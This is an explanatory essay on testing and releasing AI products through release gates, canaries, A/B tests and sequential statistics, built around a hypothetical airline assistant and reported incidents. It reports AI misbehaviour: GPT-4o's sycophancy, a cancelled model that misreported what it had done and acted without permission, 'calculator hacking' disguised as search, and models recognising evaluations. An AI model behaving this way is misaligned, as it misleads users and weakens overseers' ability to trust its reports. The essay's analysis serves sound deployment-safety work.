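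Part of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 failed answers had taken too long, which a grader reading the text can't see. The other four had gone to the wrong agent or failed because of a fault in extracting the scores. It is more worrying that the judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed. Some were cut short or in the wrong language, and some described product features that don't exist. The gate also checked for a sign of a citation but not whether the source supported the claim, and Maiorano acknowledges that an assistant could satisfy it without being accurate.

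The study does support the modest point that a separate blocking measure can stop a fault that doesn't show up in the overall success rate. A team has to break its product on purpose to learn how many faults a gate catches. The airline could make 20 faulty versions, for example by removing the instruction to check identity before a refund, and count how many the gate lets through.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

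OpenAI had a much larger set of checks when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update still made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released despite these checks.

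The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its review had these parts:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Role in the decision |
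|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Informed it |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff in real use | Informed it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block the launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
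| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Informed it |

OpenAI also checks its most advanced models for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None of the tests that could block a release was designed to detect a model that harms well-meaning users by pleasing them.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that this version, which staff called HH, was one of several candidates. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

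Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Their sources are unnamed employees, but three of them described the channel. If this account is right, the testers had identified the fault before the launch.

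OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between positive test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule those impressions.

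The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training will produce more flattery and the model will score higher on the test. A useful check has to measure something the training didn't reward, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The earlier prompt may have been part of the problem, since an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

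The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, had the same fault in a milder form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had no launch test that would have measured sycophancy.

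Tone is not a critical function for the airline's assistant, but it can be for ChatGPT, because people ask ChatGPT for advice on their health and relationships. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. An update that was live for about four days can't explain all of these cases, but they show why tone should be able to block a ChatGPT release.

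### How far OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said it would block a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality. It also committed to doing so because of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good.

For its next big launch, in August 2025, OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that compares sycophancy in the main GPT-5 model and GPT-4o. In offline tests, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the offline result has some of the weakness of the earlier A/B test, and the drop in real conversations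 is more convincing. The report also gives deception results, but it doesn't say what sycophancy or deception score would have stopped the launch.

OpenAI continued to add tests. For an October 2025 update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, it consulted more than 170 mental health experts, created new evaluation sets and compared the August and October versions on them. But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" that same month because users weren't connecting with the safer model, and that an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Someone with a usage target should not be the only person who can approve a more agreeable chatbot.

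A harmless fault can justify a lighter response than holding a release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models had begun using goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit largely to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". Staff noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress it and didn't hold the launch. That seems right, though a prompt instruction is a weaker remedy than fixing the training.

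By September 2026, the gate came earlier in the process, with OpenAI describing an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) that could block even internal use. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model, planned for October, had improved on laziness but got worse in honesty and in seeking permission. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

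OpenAI's deception tests mostly tracked progress in spring 2025, but in autumn 2026 a regression in deception helped stop a launch. This change is the best evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise. The promise about qualitative signals is harder to check, because none of these accounts describes a launch that OpenAI stopped when testers felt uneasy but the numbers looked good. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had not said who approved the GPT-4o update or what score it had to reach, and that no outsider had verified the fixes. Outside auditors could check such things, and a company can also publish its thresholds and the reasons for its exceptions.

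### Recording an override

An override is a decision to release a version that failed a check, or to hold one that passed. Some overrides are sensible, because a test can be faulty or a new version can fix something more important than it breaks. But if nobody records overrides, a company can't tell whether they were considered exceptions or a habit of ignoring the gate.

The GPT-5 report contains something close to a published override. On difficult conversations modelled on real use, the main model did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of forbidden content. OpenAI attributed some of the declines to noise but called those in threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation statistically significant. It released the model anyway, reasoning that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, scored about the same on threatening hate speech, and that staff had read the sexual exploitation outputs and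 judged the violations to be low in severity. OpenAI promised improvements in both categories.

Reading the outputs is a good reason, because it addresses how much harm the regression would do. The comparison with o4-mini is weaker, since users were moving from GPT-4o to a model that did worse. The report also said the main model had become worse at prioritizing developers' instructions over users' conflicting ones, and promised a fix. It gave no deadline or responsible person for any of these repairs, which makes it hard to tell later whether they happened.

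Suppose the airline's new version fixes a fault that delays emergency calls but raises the share of muddled answers about baggage and fares by two percentage points. The head of customer service decides to release it. The record should include the exact version, the failed check, the estimated effect of about 1,700 extra muddled answers a day, the reason for the release, and the name of the person who decided. It should also list the numbers that staff will watch after the release and set a date by which the airline will either repair the answers or withdraw the version. If the airline overrules the same check in five releases running, either the limit is wrong or the check isn't really controlling releases.

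### When a tester objects

The GPT-4o case is a strong reason to let expert testers' unease stop a release. Testers who talk to a model for hours can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Listening to them would also have done little harm, because ChatGPT's users already had a working version and could have waited a few more days.

However, people easily remember the one warning that proved right and forget those that didn't. Testers also dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and their tastes may differ from users'. After OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. A veto is also hard to check afterwards, because a company that never releases the version won't find out whether the tester was right. Someone could also use a veto to protect a favourite feature or block another team's work.

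Giving testers an absolute veto could block many more sound updates than faulty ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five of every 100 updates have a hidden behavioural fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to four faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so only about 17% of their objections would be justified.

A short hold has a much smaller downside. Holding those 19 sound updates for three days each would deprive users of 57 days of improvements. If an investigation always found the fault, and each faulty update would otherwise have been live for four days, the holds would prevent 16 days of harm. They would be worthwhile if a day of a faulty update did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a day of a sound one did good. That seems likely if the fault makes a chatbot encourage people in distress, and unlikely if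 it only makes the chatbot mention goblins too often.

The airline should use the three days to turn the objection into something others can check. If a tester thinks the assistant has become too agreeable, she can save the conversations that worried her. Engineers can then write 50 cases in which a passenger claims a refund he isn't owed, and run them on both versions. Other staff can compare pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the new version agrees to more of these claims, the airline has evidence for rejecting it and a test it can reuse.

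If nobody can turn the unease into a test in time, one named person has to decide and record the reason. The airline can release the version to a small group while watching for the behaviour the tester described. It should also keep each tester's objections and, whenever it releases a version despite one, compare the objection with what happened. After a few years it might know which testers' unease justifies a longer hold.

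### Changes that skip the gate

A release gate can't protect users from changes that bypass it. The system prompt is especially easy to change without review. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a prompt edit can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. He was discussing Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, whose prompt caused several public failures in 2025.

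At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It didn't explain who made the edit or how they got round the review.

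Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update, made on the night of July 7, to code that fed into Grok. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering.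 Grok followed the second instruction even in a thread full of hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok's replies off.

xAI found the responsible lines by testing the instructions piece by piece after the damage, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code. But a review of the prompt file might have missed them, because the change was in other code. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness didn't appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. xAI was updating that public record by hand, so outsiders couldn't rely on it to show the instructions Grok was actually using.

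This also makes it harder to judge xAI's explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had openly changed the prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that the antisemitic posts followed. The old instructions, the new one or both may have caused the posts. xAI's own tests suggest the old ones did, but nobody outside the company could repeat those tests with the complete prompt.

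A simple eval could have revealed that prompt edits were changing Grok's answers. *The New York Times* later ran Grok with several of its past prompts on 41 political questions. The Decoder describes one question, which asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but with a July prompt it gave an answer. A team could run 41 questions in a few minutes before releasing each prompt edit. That would protect against accidents and employees acting alone, but not against an owner who wants the answers to change. Musk, for example, had publicly promised to fix an answer he considered too favourable to the left.

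To close these routes, a company has to control what reaches the model, not only the files its staff review. The airline can assemble the complete instructions exactly as the model will receive them, run its tests on that text, and compute the text's fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character changes. Its servers then block any instructions whose fingerprint hasn't passed the gate. Passenger messages and booking details change with every request, so the fingerprint covers only the fixed part. Switching this protection off should require two people and leave a record.

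Emergencies still need a faster route than the full release gate. OpenAI's prompt edit on that Sunday night in April was a release too, and waiting for a full review would have left the flattering model unchanged for longer. The airline could let two engineers approve an emergency edit after a 20-minute run of its tests for refunds, cancellations and emergencies. The edit would expire after 24 hours unless it had passed the full gate.

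## Releasing in stages

After a version passes the release gate, the airline gives it to a few people at a time and widens access only while the results stay good. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Who bears the risk | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfooding | Staff, for a week | Staff | They have tried every critical function, and engineers have explained every failure |
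| Shadow run | Nobody sees its answers | Passengers whose conversations the airline copies, if the copies leak | It would have paid no more wrong refunds than the old version |
| Opt-in testers | 2,000 volunteers, for two weeks | The volunteers | Engineers have explained every failure of a critical function |
| Canary | 5% of passengers, for a week | Passengers chosen at random | Nothing has triggered the stopping rule, and staff have audited the refunds |
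| A/B test | 10% of passengers, for two weeks | Passengers chosen at random | It solves problems as often as the old version, within a margin set in advance |
| Wider release | 25%, then 50% | A growing share of passengers | Answers stay fast at the busiest hour, and errors stay within their limits |
| Full release | Everyone | Everyone | None; the old version stays ready |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that every canary have an explicit stopping rule and someone with the authority to stop it. The version also has to stay the same during the canary, or the airline would be observing something that never passed its tests. If engineers fix a fault during the canary, the repaired version is a new candidate and goes back to the release gate.

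### Staff and copied requests

Employees who use a product all day notice oddities that nobody thought to test, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-5.5's goblins. They are less likely to find faults that depend on how customers behave, because they know which requests work. They may also be using different software from customers. Before the Claude Code faults of 2026, many of Anthropic's staff used a version for testing new features instead of the public one.

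Staff are also too few to measure rare failures. If 200 airline employees each make five test refunds, a version that gets 0.1% of refunds wrong will fail about one of the 1,000, and a version that gets 0.2% wrong will fail about two, which is too small a difference to tell the versions apart.

A shadow run provides far more cases because the new version receives a copy of every request. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running reliable services, calls this teeing. It says that teeing gives representative traffic but takes more work to set up than a simple canary, and that the copies can distort the results if both versions share equipment such as a cache. It also warns that artificial requests to a billing system could lead to real charges on customers' cards. Copied refund requests could likewise trigger real refunds, so the shadow run uses the imitation payment service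 from the earlier tests.

This may be the airline's most powerful test for small declines in refund accuracy. Both versions handle the same requests. By the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of wrong refunds takes 7,850 shared cases, and one day's traffic supplies more than that. Software can compare the payments that the two versions propose, so staff need to read only the cases where the payments differ.

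A shadow run can test each of the new version's replies in a real context, but it can't show how a whole conversation with that version would go, because the passenger is talking to the old one. If the new version would have asked for a booking number and the old one asked for a surname, the passenger's next message will answer the old version's question.

OpenAI uses a related method that replays past conversations instead of copying live ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut a real conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and use another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate in real use, then compare the forecast with the actual rate after the release. The study analysed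 about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts. Among misbehaviours that both methods measure and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the usual tests. The typical forecast from the replays was wrong by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, about the same as for real conversations, but it recognised traditional evaluations almost every time.

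However, for GPT-5.4 the replays were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories where behaviour changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with a browser tool while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, particularly in the tools. OpenAI has since had a second model imitate the tools, using saved files and past tool responses. Simulated runs then passed for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%; 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

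Replays also omit some users. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and the main study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the airline's assistant missed 1% of emergencies, it would fail once in 500,000 conversations, or once every five days. A replay of one day's traffic would probably miss that failure, so the airline still needs the emergency tests in its suite.

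### Volunteers

Opt-in testers are the first outsiders to rely on the new version's answers. They know it may fail, and they know how to report a problem. Because they hold real conversations with it, they can find faults that a shadow run misses. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes invitation systems, in which a company admits a limited number of new users a day and lets them invite friends.

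Volunteers differ from other customers, though. Suppose family bookings make up 2% of refund requests, and an update breaks half of those refunds. It will cause errors in 1% of all refunds, ten times the airline's limit. If most of the volunteers are business travellers who book for families a tenth as often, only 0.1% of their refunds will fail for this reason, and the airline could easily overlook the fault. It can give the few family refunds more weight in its analysis, but it can't learn much from a handful of them.

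Volunteers are therefore more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating failure rates. If one volunteer's refund goes to the wrong person, that is a reason to investigate, however well the product performs on average.

### The canary

A canary gives the new version to randomly chosen people who didn't volunteer. Google defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and evaluating it, so sending 5% of traffic to a new version without comparing the results doesn't count. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, a navigation app, estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, where faults tend to produce visible errors.

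In Google's example, the new version of a web service fails 20% of the requests it receives. If a canary sends it 5% of requests, only 1% of all requests fail. This protects users but also hides the fault in the overall failure rate. If the airline's new version got 1% of refunds wrong, a 5% canary would raise wrong refunds across the whole service from 10 a day to 14 or 15, which could be mistaken for normal daily variation. Counting errors separately for each version would show a tenfold difference in the error rate.

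Google also advises against replacing the old version completely and then comparing this week's results with last week's. Time is one of the biggest causes of change in these results; for example, passengers ask for different things at the weekend. Running both versions at once avoids this problem. The airline assigns each passenger to a single version, because a reply from one version can change what the passenger asks next.

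Google recommends no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. A small first canary can reveal crashes and failed requests, and a larger one can reveal subtler changes. The airline also has to audit the payments, since a wrong refund won't show up as a failed request.

### How much a small canary can detect

A canary with 5% of the airline's traffic receives 500 refund requests a day. If wrong refunds normally occur in 0.1% of requests, the formula given earlier for comparing two separate groups can be used to work out how long the canary must run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise. Detecting a doubling to 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests in the canary and as many in a comparison group, or about 47 days. Detecting a jump to 1% takes roughly 1,000 requests in each, or about two days.

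| Share of passengers with the new version | Refund requests a day | Time to detect a jump to 1% | Time to detect a doubling to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 11 days | 235 days |
| 5% | 500 | 2 days | 47 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 day | 23 days |
| 25% | 2,500 | 10 hours | 9 days |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 hours | 5 days |

Small canaries therefore catch large breaks but miss small ones in rare functions. The airline can cut the 47 days to about 32 by comparing the canary with all the other passengers instead of an equally small group. Few teams could wait even that long, because some coding agents get several releases a week. Google points out that a team releasing daily can't run a week-long canary, and it strongly advises against overlapping canaries because their effects can mix.

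*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests using a changed prompt for 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the airline, using it for 5% of traffic for two days would be just enough to catch the jump to 1%, but not a doubling. To catch a doubling, the airline has to rely on its pre-release tests and the shadow run.

With a smaller canary, the airline takes longer to detect a fault, and just as many passengers are harmed in the meantime. If it needs 23,500 refunds to detect that the rate of wrong refunds has doubled, there will be about 23 extra wrong refunds before it has enough evidence, whether the canary covers 5% of passengers for 47 days or half of them for five.

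A small canary reduces harm when a problem takes equally long to detect at any canary size. Suppose the error rate has risen to 1%, and passengers whose refunds went to the wrong place complain only after three days. By then, a 5% canary will have made 15 wrong refunds, while a full release would have made 300. The airline therefore starts with a small share, when it knows least about how the version could fail, and then moves to larger shares, which provide evidence faster.

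### Checking the results every day

Suppose the airline plans a 47-day comparison but looks at the results each morning, stopping if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if the two versions are equally good, chance will push the measured difference up and down, and every morning gives it another opportunity to cross the line. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm:

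| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With daily checks, the airline would stop nearly a third of the sound versions it tried. If it kept checking forever, it would eventually stop all of them.

Pocock's method requires stronger evidence at each check. For ten checks, a significance threshold of about 1% at each one keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The statistician has to decide the number of checks in advance. Other designs start with a very strict threshold and relax it towards the end, which adds little to the length of a test. In one example in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding a check partway through raised the maximum number of people needed per group from 500 to between 502 and 519.

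A sequential test removes the need to plan the checks. One simple kind keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad version than a good one. Suppose the bad version gets 1% of refunds wrong and the good one 0.1%. A wrong refund is ten times as likely with the bad version, so it multiplies the score by 10. A correct refund is slightly less likely with the bad version (99% against 99.9%), so it multiplies the score by 0.991. Starting from 1, after *w* wrong refunds and *c* correct ones,

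score = 10^*w* × 0.991^*c*.

The airline stops the canary if the score reaches 20. Two wrong refunds among the first 150 would give a score of 26, so the airline would stop the canary on the first day.

With a good version, the score's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches the threshold of 20 is at most one in 20, even if the airline checks after every refund for a year. A version whose true error rate is 1% reaches the threshold after about 300 refund requests on average, which takes less than a day. A similar test for a doubling of the error rate takes about 8,500 requests, or 17 days. Part of the time saved comes from treating the old version's error rate as already known.

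In practice nobody knows how bad a fault will be, so Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, average the score over many possible differences between two versions. They turn the result into a p-value that stays valid whenever somebody looks at it. A commercial A/B testing service adopted their method the same year. They argue that people watching a running test are right to want to act on what they see, so statisticians should supply tests that let them.

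Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, applied sequential tests to canaries at Netflix. One test took 65 seconds to detect slower video starts, and another took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Netflix's previous tests would have needed at least 30 minutes. Lindon and colleagues also simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions, checking after every pair of observations. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the comparisons, while the sequential test raised none. The speed depends on Netflix's enormous traffic, because a test has to wait for its data to arrive. A test that uses refund requests, for example, can't run faster than the requests come in.

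A version shouldn't pass just because no alarm was raised, since a canary with little data will seldom raise one. Lindon and colleagues end a test successfully only when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. After a week, the airline's canary will have handled 3,500 refund requests. If three went wrong, which is about as many as we'd expect from a version at the limit, the airline can rule out error rates above roughly 0.22%. That is good evidence against a large break, but the error rate could still be twice the limit.

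### Soak time and A/B tests

A sequential test can justify stopping a bad version early, but the airline shouldn't promote one that looks good early, because some faults take time to appear. Soak time is the minimum period a version must spend at one stage, however good its results look. Claude Code's memory fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. At the airline, a passenger may not notice for days that a refund never arrived. The airline keeps its canary running for a full week to include a weekend, and it waits for late complaints about the last refunds before moving on. Anthropic promised soak periods for Claude Code but didn't say how long they would last.

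Once the canary has shown whether anything is badly broken, an A/B test divides people in the same way to find out which version serves them better. The airline could count how many passengers contact it again about the same problem within a week. This is closer to what matters than a grade for each answer, but it takes longer. Anthropic says that A/B tests take days or weeks to give a significant result and often don't show why a figure changed. They can also favor the wrong version, as when users preferred the more flattering GPT-4o.

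xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) gives an unusually specific schedule. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI sent a growing share of live traffic to preliminary builds of its new model without announcing it. It ran blind comparisons throughout, in which Grok 4.1 beat the previous model 64.78% of the time, and by November 17 it had released Grok 4.1 to everyone. The announcement gives neither the share of traffic on each day nor the result that would have stopped the rollout. It also refers to several builds, so the 64.78% may combine versions of different quality. A model could win most such comparisons and still have become worse at a critical function.

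### Faults that appear only at full load

A new version that needs twice as much computing power adds only 5% to the airline's total load at a 5% release, but doubles it at full release. Google says performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Slowdowns can also cause further slowdowns. In one Google service, recording the details of a failed request took more work than handling a normal one, so failures caused by an overload added more work until the service came to a halt.

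Google considers such behaviour very hard to predict and requires load tests for most launches. Some of its products attracted up to 15 times as much traffic at launch as expected. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends testing how AI agents and ordinary users compete for the same servers before a release. It also warns that recorded traffic never fully matches live traffic. The airline therefore pauses its rollout at 25% and 50%, and stays at each share through at least one busy period. A storm that grounds hundreds of flights would be a better test than a quiet day.

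Heavy load can also change an AI product's answers. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the number of requests a server processes together can alter the words a model chooses. The difference is usually harmless, but in 2025 it was part of a serious fault at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August 2025, three separate faults in this infrastructure made Claude's answers worse.

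On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had long runs of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and it reached all of its own services by September 16.

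**Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. The errors included the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier and obvious syntax errors in code. Sonnet 4 produced corrupted output until September 2. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic as saying that a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

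One fault came from the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random from the likeliest ones. On TPUs, several chips share this calculation, and the compiler made some steps use more precise numbers than others. The steps could then produce different results for which token was likeliest, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed a form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

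On August 26, 2025, it deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

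Anthropic undid the rewrite for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described this fault and the routing fault as resolved. Three days later, after users reported problems with Claude Opus 3, Anthropic undid the rewrite for that model too. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

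### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks on such changes, has engineers try them by hand, and deploys them to small canary groups first. It later said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that 10% of Claude's answers are normally poor, and that misrouting turns a good answer into a poor one for half of the requests it affects. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, poor answers rise to 10.4%, and detecting the increase takes about 90,000 graded answers in each group. If 16% are misrouted, poor answers rise to 18%, and about 290 in each group are enough.

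Spot checks were even less likely to catch the problem. An engineer who tried 50 prompts while 0.8% of requests were going to bad servers had about a one-in-three chance of reaching one, and would then have had to notice that the answer was slightly worse.

Anthropic doesn't explain in detail why its canaries missed these faults, but the faults suggest several reasons. Most of the bad answers were still fluent text, which wouldn't show up in a count of errors. The compiler fault depended on how many requests a server handled together, so a lightly loaded canary might not have triggered it. The routing fault had been present for more than three weeks before the load-balancing change made it worse. If the canary and its comparison group shared the faulty routing, both would have got worse together. Google warns about this problem and recommends checking results against fixed limits as well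 as the comparison group.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls made it harder to find examples because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported.

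Afterwards, Anthropic wrote evals that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, added a check for unexpected characters, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use and to develop tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

Outside engineers thought Anthropic needed to do more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests and criticised Anthropic for relying even more on evals. He was probably right about the compiler fault, because a short program could compare the approximate method with the exact one at many batch sizes without judging Claude's prose. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using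 three kinds of chip was worth the drawbacks for customers. It makes canary releases harder, because a good result on one kind of chip doesn't show that the others work.

### Experimenting on people who have not agreed

A passenger who asks for a refund during the canary is part of an experiment they didn't agree to. Most of the people who used Grok during xAI's "silent rollout" hadn't agreed to one either. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), a paper on sequential tests, acknowledges that people in a canary still suffer from its faults.

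The usual reply is that a full release is worse. It would give the faulty version to the passengers in the canary and to everybody else, also without their consent. If wrong refunds jumped to 1% and the airline noticed after two days, a 5% canary would have made ten wrong refunds and a full release would have made 200.

This is a good defence of canaries meant to protect people from an update the company has good reason to make. It is a weaker defence of an A/B test that gives some users a more flattering chatbot to see whether they return more often. The company creates that risk to learn something profitable, and the users would have been safer without the test.

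Medical trials are a useful comparison, although patients in them normally consent. Pocock wrote that doctors generally considered it unethical to wait for every patient's results before drawing any conclusions. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* likewise says that strong early evidence for one treatment may make stopping the trial ethically imperative. By the same reasoning, a company that puts people in a canary without asking them should at least watch the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Sequential tests make this possible without many false alarms.

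If the airline asked every passenger for permission, only volunteers would take part, and their conversations might not reveal that family refunds are broken. A reasonable compromise is to tell passengers that the airline is trying out a new version and let them switch easily to a human. The airline can also repay any loss without waiting for a complaint. It should make a new random selection for each canary so that the same passengers don't bear the risk every time. During the trial, it can send all emergencies to staff, since someone having a heart attack won't read a notice.

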